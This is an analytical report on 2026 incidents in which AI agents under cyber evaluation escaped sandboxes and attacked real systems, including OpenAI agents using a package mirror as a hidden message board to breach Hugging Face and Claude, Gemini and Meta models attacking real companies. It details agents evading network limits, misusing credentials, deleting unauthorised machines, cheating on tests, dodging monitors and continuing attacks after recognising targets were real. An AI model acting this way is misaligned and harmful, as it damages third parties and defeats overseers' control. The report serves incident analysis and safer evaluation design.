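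The 24-hour review is the clearest example from this period of a developer acting on a capability forecast before giving a model access to real systems. But the review was short, and Anthropic reports problems in its safety processes that it found only after staff had used the model. It also describes rare "reckless actions" by early versions, and the system card includes a case study in which the model worked around its permissions and covered this up. In response to the hacking results, Anthropic limited access to a small number of partners who would use the model for defence, although its scaling policy did not require this.

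In June, Anthropic released a stronger model in two configurations. Fable 5, for the public, has classifiers that detect hacking requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, for vetted partners, runs without those blocks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that it was aware at the time that these actions crossed a line. If that is right, clearer instructions about scope would prevent some violations but not all, because in these cases the model already had that information.

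### How quickly a sandbox decision ages

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite and relied on expert estimates for the rest. From each model's results, it calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

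In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. A sandbox approved a year ago would now have to contain a model with 2.8 times the task length under the November estimate, or 5.9 times under the February one. If the faster rate held, a team that planned on the slower one and reviewed its sandbox once a year would find the sandbox badly out of date by each review.

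AISI acknowledges weaknesses in the estimate. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the suite could no longer be used to measure the model's limit. The fit also relies on a small number of models, although the February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. Results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

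Task length is an imperfect guide to whether a sandbox will contain a model. A sandbox that is very hard to break in general may still have one misconfiguration that an expert could exploit in ten minutes. A model with a 16-minute task length might well exploit it too, if it resembled the tasks in AISI's suite. The trend is a reason to review a sandbox often, but engineers still have to look for the easiest way out.

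A developer also can't avoid the problem by leaving hacking out of a model's training. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and thinks its skill in them probably came from general improvement.

### The findings and controls in the GPT-5.6 card

OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* on 9 July 2026, the same month as the intrusion at Hugging Face. The card covers three models, of which Sol is the strongest, and rates all three as High, but not Critical, in cybersecurity.

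Sol solved 96.7 per cent of 63 capture-the-flag tasks that OpenAI had selected because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them. In a test called VulnLMP, Sol searched widely used, well-protected software for flaws over several days. It turned some crashes into controlled footholds but did not produce a complete working attack, which was important evidence against a Critical rating. Sol solved 7 of 11 challenges on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none five months earlier. It also completed AISI's "The Last Ones" range in 7 of 10 attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed that range in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI had reported 3 of 10 in May, so small differences in these scores deserve little weight.

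OpenAI also reported conduct that went beyond what users had asked for. In simulations of its own staff's coding work, Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, though at low rates. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or getting around security controls. In one real case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it ran the cleanup on three others. In another, it searched hidden files for stored credentials and copied them to a different machine to keep a job running.

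AISI found that Sol attempted to cheat in 12 per cent of samples in agentic hacking tests, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one task that was impossible to solve, Sol used non-sensitive credentials to run code on an external service and set off a security alert in AISI's infrastructure. This is the clearest warning in the system card for anyone setting up a hacking test, and it was public at least 16 days before agents in AISI's own tests began acting against real systems on 25 July.

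The table sets each cyber finding, and each finding about out-of-scope conduct, beside the closest control that OpenAI names in the card.

| Finding | Control named in the card | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| 96.7 per cent on 63 capture-the-flag tasks; best of the three models on ExploitGym, a test of writing exploits | Safety training; monitors that block large-scale vulnerability research by users without special access | Released product; safety training also stays with the model in some tests |
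| Days-long research on hardened software, with no complete attack | High rating, which activates the cyber safeguards | Released product |
| Irregular: 7 of 11 CyScenarioBench challenges; 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, including unknown flaws in widely used systems | Identity checks for users who want advanced cyber capabilities | Released product |
| AISI: 32-step network attack completed in 7 of 10 attempts | Ban on chained attacks against live third-party systems; account restrictions and suspensions | Released product |
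| AISI: ways around the cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours | Fixes for each reported method; further testing | Released product |
| Seriously misaligned actions in coding work, including unauthorised use of credentials | Monitoring of internal use; advice that users supervise the agent | Internal use and released product |
| AISI: attempted cheating in 12 per cent of samples; code run on an external service | None by OpenAI; AISI's own security alert detected the external activity | Test environment, detection only |
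| METR: unusually high rate of cheating on software tasks | None; METR did not treat the resulting score as robust | Neither |

Almost every control applies to the released product. Safety training is a partial exception, because it usually stays with the model during a test. OpenAI also lists security controls, including limits on outbound traffic, but these, as in its framework, are meant to protect model weights and company data.

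According to the card, CVE-Bench runs in a sandbox, and in ExploitGym the agent attacks a "restricted remote target". These restrictions are features of the benchmarks, and OpenAI does not present them as a response to Sol's results. A system card exists mainly to justify a release, so OpenAI may have tightened its test environments without recording the changes there.

AISI found that monitors that saw only Sol's actions were much less reliable than monitors that could read its reasoning. In a separate test that tempted models to cheat, Sol sometimes took steps to avoid the checks it expected. OpenAI's internal monitor reads the model's reasoning, but a contractor or institute that logs only commands and network traffic would have a weaker monitor, even if it watched every run live.

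### Ability, inclination and the target

A capability score measures how often a model succeeds when somebody directs it to attack and gives it the means. AISI stresses that it had explicitly directed Mythos Preview and given it network access. Containment depends on a model's ability, but also on how readily it takes steps outside its scope that nobody requested. An extremely able model that never took such steps would be fairly safe even in a weak sandbox, and a strong sandbox would hold a clumsy model that constantly tried to get out.

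A developer can truthfully report that a new model behaves better than the last one even though the new model is more dangerous to test. The share of runs that end in an escape is the share in which the model tries to leave its environment, multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed. If a model tries in 15 per cent of runs and succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts, 10,000 runs produce 15 escapes. If its successor tries in only 12 per cent of runs but succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts, 10,000 runs produce 60. The success rates here are invented, and the attempt rates are AISI's cheating rates for GPT-5.5 and Sol, which are only illustrative because cheating need not involve leaving the environment. But it is realistic for escapes to rise while attempts fall. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date, but said that its rare misaligned actions could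 still be very concerning because it was so capable.

Inclination is also harder to measure, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI notes that good behaviour in a test may not reflect real alignment, and that careless behaviour may come from a model's mistaken belief that it is in a toy environment. In one set of tests by Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose of the evaluation in about 70 per cent of samples. In a hacking exercise, a model is usually right to believe that the targets are fake, which makes the belief dangerous if the environment has an unnoticed connection to the internet. The exercise may also reward crossing boundaries. An agent passes an ExploitGym challenge only if it retrieves a flag from outside its authorised scope, so the environment has to separate the boundary that the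 agent should cross from the one it must not. Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published after its August Risk Report, refers to the company's "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures about model behaviour in cyber evaluations.

Simulated ranges are easier to attack than defended networks. AISI's range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. OpenAI says its simulated networks also contain less clutter than real ones, which makes the best route easier to find. These are good reasons to doubt that Mythos Preview could break into a well-run bank. They are less reassuring about containment, because the first network an escaping agent reaches belongs to the testers. The logging service that GPT-5.3-Codex exploited, for example, was part of OpenAI's own test infrastructure. If nobody watches the testers' network for attacks from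 inside, it is more like the range than like the bank's network.

The scores are also only a lower bound, as OpenAI acknowledges, and AISI's results show that a larger token budget can raise them. AISI capped its task-length tests at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. Without the cap, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length. On the range, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. OpenAI's evidence against a Critical rating was that Sol had produced no complete attack in the runs OpenAI tried. An engineer choosing a sandbox needs a stronger assurance that covers every run the team plans to make, including any that are longer or better equipped than the runs already tried.

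Cheating can instead inflate a score, since a model that exploits a fault in the test may appear more capable at the task than it is. For this reason, METR declined to treat Sol's result as a robust measurement. A forecaster may want to discard such a score, but the engineers responsible for the sandbox should keep the transcripts, because an agent that exploits faults in a test may also exploit faults in the sandbox.

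## OpenAI's July 2026 tests and the intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was already running the tests that led to the intrusion at Hugging Face when it published the GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July 2026. Agents in those tests escaped their sandboxes and, between 11 and 13 July, took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI realised this on 20 July. Its staff had seen warning signs since late May and had twice investigated what the agents were doing. The first time they let a run continue, and the second time they restarted the tests after repairs.

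Most of the public evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI's own technical report of 26 August. OpenAI had reason to word it carefully, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the incident that same week, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also limited the report to technical lessons and said it was reviewing its response processes separately, which may be why the report identifies so few decision-makers.

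Researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently examined the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI set the dates they could cover. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report or examine how the company had run its own investigation. Their work therefore can't confirm who at OpenAI knew what before the intrusion.

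### The planned containment

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, with tools such as a command line and sometimes a browser. It controlled network access separately, and the rules varied by workload. Some runs had no internet access or tools, while others had limited browsing or could install software. The tests that led to the intrusion used ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark that also appears in the GPT-5.6 card, and gave the agents no direct internet access. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package mirror that OpenAI hosted itself.

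Artifactory had internet access, which the sandboxes lacked. Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, so agents in separate runs could leave each other messages there without exploiting any flaw.

OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards, as is usual in such tests. The agents ran without cyber classifiers, the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's coding product to stay within bounds, or the second model that reviews risky commands in that product. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already used monitors to read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. That left the sandbox, the network rules and ordinary security monitoring to contain the agents.

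OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, and described the test environment as "highly isolated". In August, it wrote that the controls had balanced security and utility "based on OpenAI’s understanding of the threat at the time". But by early July, some OpenAI staff understood the threat much better than others.

### Late May: a team sees agents reach the internet

The first signs came from training runs. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it could not reach. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch them. It failed but left a file in the service. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and began leaving their own, and they gradually came to use Artifactory as a message board.

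On 26 May, agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. The team had learned that agents OpenAI had tried to isolate could communicate and that the network limits did not hold.

OpenAI does not identify the team, or say whom the team told or whether it had the authority to stop a run. The company says only that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board. The route evidently stayed open after the warning, because agents were still sending requests out through Artifactory in June and were teaching each other how to do it by the end of that month.

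Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated run used leaked login keys to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there for their internet traffic. They were allowed to read the web through a controlled cache, but not to use other people's accounts. This misuse of Hugging Face accounts came more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into the company's servers in July. OpenAI has found no connection between the two events, and nothing in its account suggests that staff noticed the first one in May.

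### 27 June: the run continues

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to gain administrator access. The next day, a security monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, in which a program checks the machines on a network for services it can connect to. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call response staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

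This advice is easier to understand in the context of a hacking test, where agents scan networks all the time and so most alerts of this kind will be false alarms. OpenAI also does not suggest that the responders knew about the administrator access, which staff discovered on 5 July. But the responders had found the cause of the alert, and it was outside the exercise. Artifactory was a supporting service that the agents had no permission to attack, and OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately.

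OpenAI doesn't say who received the advice, who made the final decision, or whether the researchers running ExploitGym took part, so it is unclear who could have overruled the advice. The responders at least knew enough to recommend a stop, and the researchers could presumably have ended their own test.

The agents stayed active in Artifactory for another week. By 29 June, they were running their own code inside the service. A stop on 27 June would have ended this activity, but it might not have prevented the July intrusion, in which agents used different flaws. The main benefit of a stop would have been giving staff time to examine Artifactory before it broke down. Someone would also have had to decide whether it was safe to start again.

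### 5–7 July: repairs and a restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage. When responders investigated on 5 July, they found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and plugins that could run commands. These were evidence of an administrator-level compromise. The responders took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

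OpenAI had a rebuilt Artifactory running at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after staff opened a security incident. Engineers removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the routes to the flaw that had given agents administrator access, and restricted the requests agents could make. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog the same day and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

OpenAI says that neither the message board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". But its on-call responders had identified the message board on 27 June. Their finding apparently had not reached the leaders of the response after eight days, and the late-May observation had not reached them after more than five weeks. The rebuild then wiped the message board as a side effect, which made the problem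 harder to see.

The responders clearly had the power to take a service offline. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what that person needed to see first. In its companion post, OpenAI promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the existing rules were not clear enough.

### Why the repairs were not enough

The repairs of 5 and 6 July mainly addressed how agents had gained administrator access. Reassessing the containment would have meant deciding whether agents this capable should have access to any shared service with an internet connection. The most important fact for that decision was that the agents had found the flaw themselves.

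OpenAI ran ExploitGym to learn whether its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Before the restart, agents had already done this to Artifactory, a commercial product on OpenAI's own network, and had kept control of it for about a week. This was in some ways better evidence of the models' capabilities than a benchmark score, because the target was a real system and nobody had told the agents to attack it. Staff seem to have treated it only as a fault in Artifactory.

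Suppose, using invented figures, that Artifactory contained ten unknown flaws, any of which could lead to the internet, and that the agents had a 5 per cent chance of finding each one during a round of tests. Their chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Repairing one flaw would reduce that only to 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent, so even a good repair may achieve little when many agents are searching the same service. Cutting Artifactory's outside connection would have closed all ten routes, but staff would have had to load the packages in advance.

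OpenAI's timeline shows that the repairs worked for a short time. At 12:56 UTC on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory failed. The attempts were a sign that something in the research environment was still trying to get out, though anyone who saw them fail could also have taken this as proof that the fix had worked.

### 8–20 July: the intrusion and its discovery

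Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, no more than about a day after the cyber tests resumed. Later that day, they set up a new message board in Artifactory. These agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the old message board and the route to the internet were both available. Rebuilding Artifactory had deleted the agents' messages, but it could not remove anything the model had learned during that training.

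On 9 July, an agent tried to connect to the internet directly, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then found a way out through Artifactory, the exception OpenAI had made to those controls for installing software.

From 11 to 13 July, agents used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's production systems. They executed code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, gained full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying it believed the agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues agree, but conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

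Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI did not stop it and says it did not know about it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Those researchers were best placed to stop the run, but without an alert they probably had no reason to do so.

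OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have been plenty of time to end the tests, but only if staff had acted on the alert. On 27 June, the run continued even though staff had an alert and knew its cause.

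Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory accounts, and responders traced this to ExploitGym. They began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

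During those hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI gives no reason for the delay. The responders must have spent some of that time finding out which workload was responsible. If they had been able to suspend all cyber tests before investigating, they might have prevented much of this second intrusion.

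On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

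### The emergency measures of 20–25 July

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. Responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and began rebuilding the compromised cluster.

OpenAI then changed the containment for its other research workloads. It required everything in the affected container system to run inside small virtual machines, and at first it denied all outbound network access. It also limited the connection to the web cache. Engineers blocked access to Artifactory and later removed it from the system.

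These measures were much broader than the repairs two weeks earlier. After the first compromise, OpenAI had fixed Artifactory and given it back to the agents. Now it assumed that agents might find another flaw, and it took away the service and the network access that would make such a flaw useful. OpenAI could have taken some of these steps on 5 July, when Artifactory was already offline, and kept the cyber tests suspended until it had a safer way to supply packages. But this would have delayed the tests, and the leaders of the response did not yet understand why the delay might be worthwhile.

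OpenAI took longer to shut down the research model. By 23 July, staff had reported stopping all workloads that used its family of models, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the intrusion, along with models derived from it. Four days later, staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which was still in light use. ExploitGym remained disabled, and OpenAI did not automatically allow less risky cyber tests to resume.

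OpenAI has since made lasting changes to its research environment. In November, it wrote that the incident had shown why it should not "rely on sandboxing alone" for highly capable models. The timeline supports this conclusion but also shows that better monitoring would not have been enough without a clear duty to act on what the monitors found.

### Was this a rare combination of conditions?

OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". ExploitGym contained impossible tasks, the model kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents diverted it from its goal. OpenAI also says the main model was a research prototype that only a few employees used and the company never intended to release.

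OpenAI had reason to expect each of these conditions. Impossible tasks had already led agents to probe Artifactory in May, and OpenAI accepts that it cannot easily guarantee that every task in a large training run is solvable. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that some of their tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI's later analysis linked most of the message-board discussion to tasks that no model had solved. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and had given some agents far more compute for reasoning than its customers can use. One team had seen the messages in late May, and the on-call responders had seen them on 27 June.

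The conditions were also connected. An agent that refuses to give up is more likely to search its surroundings when a task is impossible, and an agent that searches a shared package service is more likely to find messages there. The three conditions were therefore more likely to coincide than independent ones, which would occur together only once in a million runs if each occurred in one run in a hundred. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. With so many, even a combination that was rare for a single agent could be likely to occur somewhere, and the message board allowed one agent's discovery to spread to hundreds of others.

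GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved in the intrusion, although the research model drove it and OpenAI is right to distinguish that model from its products. Running with reduced safeguards, one Sol agent reproduced an attack on a Hugging Face server, and another copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. On 19 July, a third model recovered keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory. Attempts to get around restrictions were therefore not limited to the research model, although Sol's agents could build on methods it had worked out.

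OpenAI had seen similar behaviour elsewhere. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discusses an internal model, known for disproving a mathematical conjecture, that the company took offline because of serious misbehaviour. OpenAI built new safeguards before letting staff use it again. So the company was willing to temporarily stop using a valuable model when the people in charge recognised the problem.

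In its first disclosure, OpenAI described the prototype as "an even more capable pre-release model" than Sol, but it clarified a week later that it had never planned a release. The distinction matters little for containment, because the model was running on a network with a route to the internet either way. If anything, the lack of a planned release may have made the model easier to overlook, because OpenAI's safety framework tied most of its safeguards for High models to a public release or to large-scale use inside the company.

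The strongest part of OpenAI's defence is that the flaws were new. Engineers could not have blocked the route that agents used on 8 July if nobody knew it existed. But by 5 July they knew that agents could find new flaws in Artifactory, and this was enough to justify a stricter environment.

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes emails in which two employees warned executives, months before the intrusion, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. They also said no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for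 reporting them. The emails raised a general concern about monitoring, which was the weakest part of the July tests, but they did not predict an attack on an outside company.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the companion post, published the same day, says that they "should have". "Should have" fits the evidence better, at least from 5 July, when responders had proof that agents had taken over the service that connected their sandboxes to the internet.

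## Tests run by outside evaluators: Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute

In tests built by two outside evaluators, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the agents' machines were already connected to the internet, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find flaws in a package server to get online. At Irregular, which builds hacking tests for several developers, the connection was a mistake, and Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access. AISI had deliberately enabled the connection so that agents could download tools. Agents took action against real organisations in both evaluators' tests, and most of the evidence about why comes from the companies and the institute involved.

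### An open connection that nobody checked

Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. It found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. In each incident, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems while working with an environment built by Irregular. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

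All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks. In the prompt, Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. These instructions would have been harmless on a closed network, where every machine Claude could reach would have been part of the exercise, but on an open network they gave Claude a reason to treat any website it found as a legitimate target.

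In their accounts, neither company says which of them was supposed to confirm that the network was closed. Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular built the environment, so Anthropic was evidently relying on Irregular for the isolation. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) carries a correction to the same effect. In Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, a person familiar with the matter says that the sandbox had internet access to make the tests realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular may therefore have thought that its customers knew about the connection.

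However, Irregular's August post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, describes the access as unintentional. Both versions could be true if Irregular allowed internet access for some tests and accidentally left it on for others, though no published account confirms this.

Regardless of who was responsible, an engineer could easily have checked for internet access by trying to load an outside web page from the test machine before the first run. Anthropic accepts that it would have helped to carefully validate every path to the internet and monitor the logs live, and that both companies could have read the transcripts and network records more thoroughly. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. It also wants to recheck environments before each run, because a name that was fictional when an engineer chose it may since have become a real website.

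Irregular argues that these incidents were hard to spot. Ordinary security tools also flag the attacks that a hacking test permits, and the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This makes detection difficult if a monitor has to judge whether each attack is permitted. But Anthropic expected these tests to have no internet access, so any connection to an outside address was a fault, whatever the agent was doing with it, and a simple alarm on outbound traffic would have caught it. The same alarm would not have helped AISI, whose agents were supposed to go online.

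Irregular puts the incident rate at no more than 1 in 10,000 simulations, but it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At that upper limit, running 5,000 simulations before every release would produce about one incident every two releases. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results, which leaves little time to read the transcript of a run that may last more than a day.

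### What the Claude models did

For one test, Irregular invented a medium-sized company and asked the model to help a malicious employee steal data from it. The company's name turned out to match a real web domain. The instructions included the simulated company's internal addresses, and in most runs the model stayed there. But in four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data.

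In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 went to much greater lengths. In its scenario, it found a document telling new employees of a fictional company to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It first needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a scanner that a security company used to check new packages for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials from the scanner to get further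 into that company's systems.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because the systems gave the year as 2026 and it did not recognise the certificate authorities securing its connections, although the authorities were genuine. It never reconsidered, and when automated scanners began installing the package, it assumed they were part of the exercise.

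The third model was an unreleased research model. It could not reach its fictional target either, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic saw a tentatively hopeful pattern because the newest model was the one that stopped without being asked. It also cautioned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, and that even this model had gone further than it should. Results from a second assessment, published on 9 September, supported that caution. Anthropic reran the research model from different points in the transcript, and the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. The order of release does not show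 steady improvement either, since Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and Anthropic now considers its conduct the most worrying of the three.

The September assessment also added to the harm reported in July. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It had also found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. This brought the total to seven runs, all in environments built by the same contractor, and the earliest was now from January rather than April. If someone had read the January transcript at the time, Anthropic and Irregular might have discovered the open connection months before Mythos 5 used it.

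None of these intrusions required the kind of skill that would give a model a high cyber rating. Claude got in through weak passwords and pages that required no login, and Irregular says that most frontier models found the real company's domain easy to exploit. The models did need persistence, since each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model that gives up after an hour might never discover that its machine is online, so many uneventful tests with older models would be poor evidence that an environment is closed. For these tests, a measure of how long a model can keep working on a problem would have been a better reason to recheck the network than a score for writing exploits.

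### One contractor, four developers

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later. On 4 August, AISI published an account of incidents in its own testing, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed Irregular's findings. OpenAI's case closely resembled Anthropic's. An unnamed OpenAI model was looking for a fictional target, reached a real website with the same name and exploited a basic vulnerability there. The prompt had also ruled out internet access.

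On 5 August, Meta also reported that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside service, which the company did not identify. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", whereas Anthropic had spoken of a misunderstanding. Irregular replied that the problem was the same one Anthropic had described and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network* repeats a claim by the news site The Information that the model also changed the victim's internal systems.

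Google took much longer to confirm that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. It did so only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. One of the companies shared its name with the fictional target, and Gemini guessed a password to get in, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In the other two cases, it searched the web and found credentials in public repositories. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, so Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for an announcement because Gemini had stopped itself in each case, so the safety checks had worked.

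This is a weak reason. Gemini stopped only after it had used a guessed password and other companies' credentials, so the checks had already failed to keep it out. Anthropic's reruns also suggest that a model that stops once may not stop the next time. Other developers and testers could have learned from the incident regardless of how Gemini behaved.

| Developer and model | What the model reached | Whether it stopped | Public disclosure |
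|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | Third-party systems | Not described in detail | 9 September |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Company with the fictional target's name | No | 30 July |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its package; a security company's database | No | 30 July |
| Anthropic, research model | One company's online application | Yes, after breaking in | 30 July |
| OpenAI, unnamed model | Website with the fictional target's name | Not disclosed | 4 August |
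| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Unidentified outside service | Not disclosed | 5 August |
| Google, Gemini | Three companies | Yes, after getting in | 18 September |

Irregular maintains that the public disclosures all concern one issue, which arose from "a single evaluation scenario", rather than materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents disclosed in July involved a different scenario. Irregular's post-mortem deals mainly with the matching company name and does not give a total number of incidents.

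Security experts criticized Irregular's post-mortem. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who points out that several intrusions with a shared cause are still several intrusions. He also notes that Irregular gives three incompatible explanations for the matching name: human oversight, the real domain not being widely known, and the possibility that new domains appear after engineers have designed a test. The proposed remedy, continuous rechecking, would directly address only the last of these. The post-mortem also doesn't provide dates or name anyone responsible for the repairs, so an outsider can't verify that they work.

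When four competitors hire the same outside tester, a mistake in its test environment can affect all of them, and no developer has a reason to suspect that the others are seeing the same thing. Sharing a contractor did help once somebody had noticed, because Irregular could warn its other customers within days. Rival companies might have been slower to warn each other.

### AISI's deliberate connection

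AISI tested seven models in 122 runs from 25 to 28 July to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. OpenAI describes the task as breaking through three connected simulated environments to retrieve a final flag. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

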